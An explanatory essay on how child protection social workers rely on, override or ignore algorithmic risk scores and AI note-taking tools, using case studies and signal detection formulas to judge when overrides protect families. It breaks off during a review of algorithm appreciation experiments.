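# Disuse and Misuse of Algorithmic Decision Aids by Social Workers, and What They Mean for Human Oversight

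## Decision aids in frontline work and how their use goes wrong

A decision aid is software that gives professionals a score, a recommendation or a draft but leaves the decision to them. Public agencies supply these aids to frontline professionals, such as social workers, judges and employment advisers, who decide individual cases. In child protection, the most debated kind is the risk score, a number that predicts a future event such as a child's removal from home. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has provided one to its child abuse hotline staff since August 2016.

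The standard defence of these aids is that a person still decides. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the purpose of its score as "to support, not replace, professional judgment". This defence holds only if the professional notices when the software is wrong and acts on it. Some professionals distrust the software, which could make them better at checking it because they do not take a score on faith. But a social worker who ignores every score has no way of telling a bad one from a good one, so distrust could also make the checking worse. How far human oversight can be relied on depends on which effect distrust has, and when.

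### One report, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher in a large Colorado county suspects neglect at a pupil's home and calls the child protection hotline. About three quarters of the county's reports come from people the law requires to report, such as teachers, according to *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a risk score there. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. If the concern is immediate, a supervisor can order an investigation at once, as *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how screeners work with such scores, records in its Colorado partner county. Most reports wait until the next weekday morning, when a team of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, reviews them.

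Someone reads the allegation aloud. One team member searches the family's child welfare history, criminal justice contact and other records, one source at a time, while another types the main points into a shared document. Then a team member, usually the supervisor, opens the decision aid and reads out a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household. The team talks until everyone agrees. This discussion is short. In the county that the *Sibyl* researchers visited, which did not yet have the score, it took about one to two minutes. The team can screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation, sometimes with an offer of voluntary help. Screened-out families often never learn that anyone reported them. The teams in the trial screened in about 30 per cent of reports.

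An investigator who takes the case does not get the score. The investigator visits the home, decides whether the evidence supports the allegation, and may recommend services or, in extreme situations, the child's removal.

Agencies divide the work of screening reports differently. In Allegheny County, a single call screener collects the information, generates the score and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed this process for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. For some high-scoring reports, the county's software preselects an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees has to enter an override, meaning a decision that departs from what the aid recommends or implies.

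The Colorado score comes from a statistical model that its developers fitted to about 500,000 past child reports. It estimates the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. When one child who was later removed and one who was not are picked at random, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76 per cent of the time, so the score is useful but far from certain. The chance of removal is below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at a score of 15, and 48 per cent at the top score of 20, so slightly more than half of the children with the top score stay at home.

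Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. The model does not use the allegation that the teacher has just made. Grimon and Mills give two examples from staff training. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

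Workers often have information that the model lacks. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff sent an investigator after the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting. Screeners also told Kawakami and colleagues about parents who repeatedly report each other during a dispute. Each report can raise the score even if the danger to the child hasn't changed.

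The model's advantage is that it can draw on more data than a worker can. Call workers in Allegheny County can consult hundreds of data elements on the people named in a report, but De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that nobody can use all of them systematically in each case. The county wanted a summary of this data that would help most when the call itself gave little or inconclusive information.

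Frontline discretion is the authority to weigh the score against the particulars of a case. This discretion is limited because the law settles some cases regardless of the score, investigators are scarce, and software defaults make one answer easier to give than the other. Discretion also extends beyond the hotline. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency, maps algorithms at several later points in a case.

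### Checklists, scores and drafted records

Checklists are the oldest decision aids and still the most common in American child protection. A worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, and the form gives a risk level. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) reports that about two thirds of US states use a version of one such system, Structured Decision Making. The department, which has an interest in how checklists compare with predictive models, says that checklists have to be brief, that many items call for subjective judgement, and that workers fill them in wrongly.

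Predictive risk scores take their inputs from administrative databases, so the worker enters little or nothing. This removes some data entry errors but makes it harder for the worker to see what produced the score. A worker who fills in a checklist can see which answer raised the result. The Colorado teams knew what kinds of data went into their score and what it predicted, but the screen did not show why a given child scored 17.

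The newest aids use generative AI to summarise meetings and referrals. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes how dozens of local authorities in England are piloting tools that record a social worker's meeting with a family, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. The British charity CARE (2026), citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, reports that 85 authorities use AI transcription in social care. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which bars people from working with children, attaches an AI-written summary to the referrals its caseworkers read, around 1,200 cases a month, and has published no accuracy figure.

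Drafted text has to be checked differently from a score. A team can disagree with a score and carry on because the score is separate from the evidence, but an invented sentence in a case note becomes part of the evidence. To catch it, the social worker has to compare the draft with the recording or with their own memory, and colleagues who open the file a year later can't do either.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

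The terms for how the use of decision aids goes wrong come from research on aircraft, ships and factories. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the person working with automation voluntarily switches it on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. None of these terms implies bad intent, and "abuse" here does not have its usual child protection meaning.

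Staff in the Colorado trial used the tool even though they could leave it closed without penalty. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one, and they did not follow it mechanically.

In one case of misuse, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT when drafting a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The state's information commissioner examined the case in OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The court report misdescribed a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes, and its errors played down the risk to the child. iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report* noted that the errors did not change the outcome of the case, but the worker, the one person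 in a position to recognise them, had not corrected them. Misuse can have several causes, including automation bias, a tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available information.

Disuse is harder to establish. In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's emphasis on history and its lack of context, and they seldom changed their decision. This may be disuse, but it counts as disuse only if following the score would have led to better decisions. Given what the Colorado model leaves out, the caseworkers' explanation could well be correct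 in many cases.

The clearest example of abuse is Rapid Safety Feedback, a programme that Illinois ended in 2017. The programme, from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology, scored children named in hotline allegations for their risk of death or serious injury within two years. It gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 per cent or higher, and 369 children under nine a probability of 100 per cent, according to Chicago Tribune figures reproduced in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017). The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers, while the software gave little warning of well-publicised deaths. The director of the state's child welfare agency said that it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017).

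The developer, Eckerd Connects, disputed the account. It replied that a score showed how closely a child matched past cases and was not a forecast of death, that the wording on the agency's portal had been confusing, and that it recommended the scores for experienced reviewers trained in the model, not for frontline caseworkers. If so, the case fits Parasuraman and Riley's definition even better, because caseworkers were seeing mislabeled scores intended for reviewers.

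Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse of automation promotes both misuse and disuse. It leads to disuse through false alarms, which can far outnumber correct ones when the event is rare. Let p be the share of children who will come to serious harm, h the share of those children whom the tool flags, and f the share of all other children whom it flags. The proportion of alarms that are correct is hp / (hp + f(1 − p)). Take invented figures that are generous to the tool: p is 1 per cent, h is 90 per cent and f is 10 per cent. Among 10,000 children, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who will come to harm, along with 990 who will not, so only one alarm in twelve is correct. A caseworker who follows up a few dozen alarms will learn to discount later ones, including those that are correct. Designers produce this reaction in sensible staff when they set the alarm threshold without considering how rare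 the event is.

Misuse begins when software takes over part of a job and leaves the person the rest, which is often monitoring. Parasuraman and Riley called this the operator's role as a by-product. AI transcription in British social work has some of these features. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports findings from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. Almost all of the social workers saw real benefits. The authorities' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. Social workers took full responsibility for the output but differed widely on how much checking it needed. When an authority measures the time a tool saves, staff have a reason to skimp on checking, because checking reduces that saving. Some false entries have reached official records,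 including mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts. It is unclear how often this happens or how many errors social workers catch first.

### Trust that matches the system

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See proposed aiming for calibrated trust, which matches what a system can do. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trusting a system more than its capability warrants can lead to misuse, and trusting it less can lead to disuse, so telling staff to trust an aid more, or less, will not cure both problems.

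Trust can be right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See added further measures. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole system. A Colorado team with good specificity would rely on the score as a summary of the family's history but give it no weight as evidence about the current allegation. A team with good resolution would rely on it less for the 29 per cent of children whose families had no history on file. A social worker who thinks the tool "about half reliable" in every case shows neither resolution nor specificity.

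Being wary of automation does not necessarily make people better at detecting its failures. In a laboratory study that Lee and See cite, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) measured how complacent people were towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent participants detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the less complacent ones 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. This is only one condition in one experiment, and it did not involve social workers.

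### Aversion, disuse, override and oversight

Debates about social workers and AI tend to run together four things that call for different evidence:

- Algorithm aversion is an attitude, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm has the better record. A questionnaire can pick it up.
- Disuse is a habit. It shows over many decisions, and only to someone who knows how those decisions turned out.
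- An override is a single act, which a case file can record.
- Oversight is a function: finding the aid's errors and stopping them before they do harm.

None of these guarantees any of the others. The Allegheny staff who overrode the score of the child with the jailed father could still have thought well of the tool. A screener who dislikes the tool may follow it all day because the queue is long. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) identifies three causes. People may fail to recognise that they have a choice between the automation and another method, they may misjudge how good each is, or they may knowingly take the worse option. Aversion bears most directly on misjudgment. Better information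 about the tool could correct that, but it would do little for a screener who knows the score is wrong and accepts it to avoid the paperwork.

Oversight also takes place at two levels. In case-level oversight, a person checks the aid's output in one case, as when the supervisor reviews a high score. In system-level oversight, an organisation considers whether to change, restrict or withdraw the aid. Illinois caseworkers could disregard an alert, but only the agency could end the programme. In Victoria the case-level check failed, and the commissioner then directed the department to block a range of generative AI tools. Allegheny County's first model also predicted repeat reports to the hotline. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, and this flaw affected every case.

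The two levels depend on different knowledge. A call screener can find out that a father is in jail, but an analyst working from the database won't. The analyst can see that scores are too high for a whole group of families, which a screener handling one report at a time could hardly detect. Staff disagreement can connect the two levels if someone records the reasons for it and someone with the power to change the tool reads them.

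## How to tell a protective override from a harmful one

An override corrects a mistake if the aid was wrong and creates one if the aid was right. Whether a social worker's overrides protect families overall depends on how often each happens, and a short formula compares the two.

### A formula for joint errors

Suppose for now that every case in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen in a report, has one correct answer. The aid gives the wrong answer in a share e of cases. The worker overrides a share h of the wrong answers (the catch rate) and a share f of the correct ones (the false override rate). In the earlier calculation about alarms, h and f described the tool, but here they describe the worker. With only two options, an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

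A mistake can then get through in two ways. The worker lets a wrong answer stand, which happens in e(1 − h) of all cases, or overturns a right one, which happens in (1 − e)f. Together they make the joint error rate:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

If nobody ever overrode the aid, the error rate would be e. Overriding improves on this when the joint rate is below e, which means that eh must be larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition is:

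h/f > (1 − e)/e

A worker's overrides correct more errors than they introduce only if the worker is more likely to override a wrong output than a right one, by a ratio greater than the odds that the aid is correct. If the aid errs in 10 per cent of cases, those odds are 9 to 1, so the worker has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it errs in 40 per cent of cases, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. A worker who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, and makes things worse with any aid that is right more than half the time.

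The table applies the formula to three invented workers, each handling 1,000 cases with each of two tools.

| Worker | Catch rate (h) | False override rate (f) | Errors, tool wrong in 10% of cases | Errors, tool wrong in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 100 | 400 |
| Deferential | 33% | 1% | 76 | 274 |
| Moderate | 60% | 5% | 85 | 190 |
| Wary | 81% | 15% | 154 | 166 |

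The wary worker catches the most wrong outputs with either tool. But the good tool gets only 100 outputs wrong and 900 right. The wary worker misses 19 of the errors and adds 135 by overriding correct outputs, for a total of 154, more than the 100 the tool would have made alone. With the bad tool, a worker with the same habits misses 76 errors and adds 90, for a total of 166, the lowest of the three workers. Whether wariness harms or protects families therefore depends on how accurate the tool is.

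### Ability and readiness

The three workers differ in how readily they override, but they are almost equally able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two. With each output, the worker has some evidence that it may be wrong, such as a high score for a child whose only risky relative is in jail. This evidence tends to be stronger for wrong outputs than for right ones, but the two overlap. The worker overrides when the evidence passes a personal threshold.

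Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average from right ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the notation used here are d′ = Z(h) − Z(f) and c = −0.5[Z(h) + Z(f)], where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. All three workers in the table have a d′ of about 1.9. Their criteria are about 1.4 for the deferential worker, 0.7 for the moderate one and 0.1 for the wary one.

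Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this distinction to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight requires reliable detection of errors, and they ask separately what affects sensitivity and what affects the tendency to report an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that detection depends partly on whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and partly on whether the person can recognise them. A screener who sees only the number 17, with no information about what produced it, has few cues to work with, however alert they are.

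Algorithm aversion by itself changes only the criterion. It makes a worker more likely to override the tool but no better at telling which outputs are wrong. Aversion could indirectly raise sensitivity if it led the worker to spend longer on the file or phone the school. It could also lower sensitivity if the worker stopped looking at the score and missed a discrepancy worth investigating.

Getting better at telling wrong outputs from right ones reduces errors with both tools. Suppose better records let the moderate worker catch 80 per cent of wrong outputs while still overriding 5 per cent of right ones. Errors per 1,000 cases would fall to 65 with the good tool and 110 with the bad one, compared with the table's lowest figures of 76 and 166.

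For a given level of ability, there is also a best threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates it from the probability of the event to be detected (here, an error by the aid), the detector's sensitivity, and the relative harms and benefits of the outcomes. If overriding correct advice and accepting wrong advice are equally bad, and d′ is 1.9, the best threshold gives about 74 errors with the good tool and 166 with the bad one. The deferential worker is nearly ideal for the good tool and the wary worker for the bad one. Someone who knew which tool they had, or which kinds of case it handled badly, could switch between the two habits, which is what Lee and See's calibrated trust would look like in practice.

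The way software presents its output can also change how much evidence people require before making a judgement. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group had no AI help, three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and a fifth could explore the AI's evidence but got no recommendation. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying a theme was present, by 0.19 to 0.34 on the criterion scale. People who only explored the AI's evidence kept roughly the same threshold as those with no AI. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups.

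The criterion in this experiment applies to the task itself, so a similar shift in child protection would mean a team needing less evidence to investigate, rather than overriding the algorithm less often. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but showed no difference in criterion. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise does not protect people from the shift, but their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have missed the change in the kinds of errors people made.

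The same analysis works for whole organisations. *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality* (Mumpower and McClelland, 2014) treats the US child welfare system as a detector and separates its accuracy from its tendency to warn too much or too little.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The table counts all errors equally, but most agencies would consider a missed case of serious abuse worse than a needless investigation. A needless investigation still intrudes on a family and takes up an investigator whom another child may need.

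If an agency decides that one missed case is as bad as five needless investigations, the bar for h/f depends on the direction of the override. When the aid recommends screening out, an uncaught error is a missed case and a false override is a needless investigation, so the bar falls to a fifth of its former level. When the aid recommends screening in, the reverse is true, and the bar rises to five times its former level. For a tool that errs in 10 per cent of cases in both directions, the bar of 9 becomes 1.8 for overriding a screen-out and 45 for overriding a screen-in.

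The wary worker's ratio is 5.4. If each needless investigation counts as one unit of harm, following the tool alone causes 500 units per 1,000 recommendations to screen out. The wary worker causes 230, the fewest of the three workers. Per 1,000 recommendations to screen in, the tool alone causes 100 units and the wary worker 694. Even the deferential worker does slightly worse than the tool there, at 112. In this office, wariness therefore reduces harm only when it leads to more visits.

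The two error rates are rarely equal in practice. When serious harm is rare, recommendations to investigate are wrong much more often than recommendations not to. In the earlier example, only one alarm in twelve was correct. If the agency considers a missed case five times as bad as a needless investigation, ignoring every alarm from such a tool would do less harm than following every alarm. Following them all would do less harm only if the agency considered a missed case worse than eleven needless investigations.

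Statistics can't determine how much weight to give needless action relative to a missed case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a study of bail decisions, sets the loss from a missed case at one and allows the loss from needless action to be equal or different. An agency that calls an override harmful has already chosen a weight, even if only implicitly.

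### Why counting overrides is not enough

Agencies can easily count overrides, but the override rate doesn't show whether those overrides prevent errors or cause them. The rate is eh + (1 − e)f, where e is the tool's error rate, h is the share of its wrong outputs that the worker overrides, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the worker overrides. All three are unknown. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and a worker overrides 60 per cent of its wrong outputs and 5 per cent of its correct ones. That worker overrides 10.5 per cent of all outputs and makes 85 errors per 1,000 cases. A worker who overrode 10.5 per cent of outputs at random would make 184.

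Extreme override rates can also mislead. The deferential worker overrides the good tool in only 4 per cent of cases, which could look like rubber-stamping, but makes close to the fewest errors their ability allows. The wary worker overrides the bad tool in 41 per cent of cases, which could look like disuse, but this is also close to the best possible result. To tell whether a low override rate reflects misuse or a high one reflects disuse, reviewers need to know how often the tool was wrong and in which cases.

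In a bail study in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation on whether to require cash bail. Without seeing the recommendation, the judge decided differently from it in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it reduced the disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about a quarter of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendation every time would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing bail on more people who would not have reoffended. The judge's frequent departures from the tool therefore don't by themselves show disuse.

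### Measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an aid's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it, and found little agreement on how to do so. Many of the experiments also recorded how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was right. Trust ratings don't show this either, since people can express high trust in a system whose answers match their own.

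The simplest measures are close to the formula above. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes students looking for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs. Before answering, each student saw the verdict of an aid that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as the chance of a human error when the aid was wrong (corresponding to 1 − h) and disuse as the chance of a human error when the aid was right (corresponding to f). Misuse was 0.27 and disuse was 0.13, though they estimated both from signal detection curves, not simple counts.

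Disuse can cause more errors than misuse even when, as in those figures, the misuse rate is higher, because an accurate aid gives people more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. If the two rates held for an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 photographs would produce 117 errors from wrongly rejecting its advice and 27 from wrongly following it. Estimating the consequences therefore requires the tool's error rate as well as the conditional rates, which describe only the person's behaviour.

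These simple measures have another weakness. If a worker and an aid independently reach the same wrong answer, the result counts as over-reliance, even though the aid may not have influenced the worker at all. Two newer measures avoid this by recording the person's own decision before the advice appears. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out the formulas, which reduce to the following:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the aid's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right.
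- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong.

If people rarely change an answer that the aid agrees with, the catch rate h is roughly the chance that the worker was right before seeing a wrong output, multiplied by RSR. A social worker who would get 60 per cent of such cases right alone, and who stands firm in 80 per cent of those, has a catch rate of 48 per cent. Encouraging the worker to stand firm can raise it to 60 per cent at most, and raising it further requires better judgement or information.

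Another approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, is to judge whether the technology's influence improved or worsened the person's decisions. It uses the same before-and-after comparison, which ordinary casework seldom provides because a Colorado team hears the score during its discussion and doesn't record a separate decision first. The people in the experiments were also unlike social workers, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants.

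Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because a sensible person can follow advice that was very likely to be correct and still be unlucky. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level an ideally rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Performance can fall short through reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and through discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

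Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which participants answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the lost performance. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Telling participants to be more sceptical of all its advice would have barely improved their performance.

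### Outcomes that are missing or changed by the decision

The formula assumes that someone can find out whether each output was right. Laboratory tasks often allow this because the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone decides. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of estimating the nutritional content of food or counting objects. In child protection, the decision affects both what happens and what the agency learns about it.

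Statisticians use the term "selective labels problem" for cases where an agency observes some outcomes only after one of the possible decisions. If a team screens out a report, nobody visits, so the agency won't learn what an investigator would have found, and if the team screens it in, the agency won't learn what would have happened without the visit.

An investigation can also change the outcome. Suppose the aid gives a child a low score, the team overrides it, and the investigator arranges help that prevents serious harm. The records will show a low score and no later removal, so a protective override will look like a mistaken one. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe the same problem in the tools themselves. A model fitted to past outcomes estimates risk under the agency's past decisions, so it underestimates the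 danger to children who were safe only because the agency stepped in. They propose estimating the risk a child would face without an investigation.

Coston and colleagues' method needs the data to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They think this requirement may be reasonable for hotline screening, where the recorded data cover most of what screeners use. Yet an override is most valuable when the worker knows something that isn't in the database. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decisions depend on such unrecorded information, researchers can only establish a range of possible results unless they make further assumptions, which makes it harder to prove that the worker caught an error.

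Randomisation partly solves this problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomise whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. Their method could be applied to child protection, where some reported children would come to no harm without an investigation. The agency screens out some of these children, and later records can show that they stayed safe. It investigates the rest needlessly, and nobody can count those investigations directly. But random assignment makes the total share of such children the same, apart from chance, for teams with and without the aid. So if teams with the aid correctly screen out three more children in every 100 reported, they must also carry out three fewer needless investigations, whatever that share is.

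This works only if the records cover harm to screened-out children and the aid affects families solely through the team's decision. The method measures the effect of showing the aid, not h or f. For an aid acting alone, it usually gives only upper and lower limits. Grimon and Mills likewise had to calculate limits for their Colorado tool, because they could not legally or practically run a trial group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions.

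### When the prediction is not the aim

Even with complete records, people would still disagree about what counts as an error, because the Colorado score predicts removal from home, while the agency's aim is to keep children safe. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that many children are at risk in ways that call for help but not for removal. An agency that investigated only cases likely to end in removal could neglect those children, and families would come to see it as an adversary.

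De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that hotline workers consistently treated as high risk but whose risk a model predicting removal did not fully capture. Investigating such a family after a low score is a false override when judged by removals, but may be correct when judged by the agency's aim. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the workers' agreement does not prove them right, since they could share a mistaken belief or a prejudice.

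Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one imagines that the model predicts its target perfectly and asks what concerns remain. If the model forecast removals perfectly, e would be zero when measured against removals, and the formula would classify every override as harmful. Yet a social worker could still have good reason to visit a family whose child will never enter foster care. The same difficulty arises in holding overseers to account. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, without a stable idea of the true outcome, it is hard to establish that an aid improperly influenced the person checking it.

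A child's risk of serious harm also differs from how much an investigation would reduce it. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent chance of serious harm without an investigation and a 38 per cent chance with one. Another has a 15 per cent chance without an investigation and a 5 per cent chance with one. An accurate risk score ranks the first child higher, but a team that can send only one investigator would prevent more harm, on average, by sending them to the second.

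Coston and colleagues distinguish between targeting the riskiest cases and targeting those most responsive to intervention. They note that child welfare agencies aim at the riskiest because they have to respond whenever there is significant suspicion of danger. Grimon and Mills suggest, as one explanation consistent with their results, that the Colorado teams nevertheless weighed how much an investigation would add. If so, some departures from the score were neither disuse nor the correction of a faulty prediction, because a team could be right to send its investigator elsewhere even when the score was accurate.

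## Experiments on rejecting and over-following algorithmic advice

Researchers can avoid most of these problems in a laboratory, because they know the right answer to every question and decide when the aid will be wrong. Psychologists who study forecasting have mostly used this control to find out why people reject good advice, while those who study aircraft cockpits have used it to find out why people follow bad advice.

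### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the five experiments that made the subject popular. In three, participants played an admissions officer, reading eight facts from a real business student's application and predicting how the student had ranked among classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. The samples ranged from 206 people in a university laboratory to 1,036 online.

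Most participants began with 10 or 15 practice cases in which, depending on their group, they saw how well the model did, how well a human forecaster did, or both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or the human's would determine their cash bonus. The human forecaster was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger.

The model's predictions of student success correlated at 0.53 with the actual results, compared with 0.16 for the human predictions. For airline passengers, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.69. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, generally even when they had just seen it outperform the human.

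The size of the effect varied widely. The published test statistics imply that seeing both sets of results correlated with rejecting the model at 0.38 in the first student experiment, 0.23 when the human was a stranger, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments. By the usual conventions, the first correlation is moderate and the rest are small.

People judged the model and human forecasters by different standards. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, but seeing the larger human errors did not significantly change confidence in the human. Participants in the later experiments also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and finding underappreciated candidates.

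These results measure whether participants were willing to let the model make all their remaining predictions. They had to accept or reject it for the whole set, so they never had to work out which of its predictions were wrong. They also saw the true answer after each practice case, which social workers rarely do. A hotline team is more likely to learn of a tool's failure through one memorable case, which may not have the same effect as 15 rounds of feedback.

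### Letting people adjust the output

The same researchers then looked for a way to get people to accept an imperfect model. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted the mathematics test results of 20 school pupils. They were told in advance that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

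People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. Those who chose the model with a limit of 10 percentiles moved its forecasts by only 5 on average.

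The option to change the model's output by two percentiles led people to adopt the model, but it gave them almost no power to correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles. An agency whose staff ignore a good tool could reduce disuse by offering the same option, but the catch rate might not change.

Another group had a power closer to a caseworker's power to override. They could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts with figures of their own, so they had to judge which forecasts most needed correcting. In the first experiment, this group forecast better than people who couldn't change the model. In the second, which used the airline task and 1,040 people, 77 per cent of the group chose the model, compared with 47 per cent of those who couldn't change it, but the group's forecasts were no better. Dietvorst and colleagues say this was because the people in the group who turned the model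 down forecast especially badly, and because some of those who accepted it made large changes that cancelled out much of its advantage.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. They measured how far a person moves towards advice after receiving it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

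Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 pounds, and changes the guess to 153. The guess moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and a person who adopts it fully scores 1.

Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same numerical advice but told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The researchers measured "weight on advice", which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning they adopted it fully. Among 202 people estimating how much a man weighed, it was 0.45 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 for advice labeled as other people's, a difference of 0.42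 standard deviations. Among 215 people predicting the chart positions of songs, the figures were 0.37 and 0.21. Even when 286 people predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive, they were 0.38 and 0.26.

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, these researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight than the human advisers.

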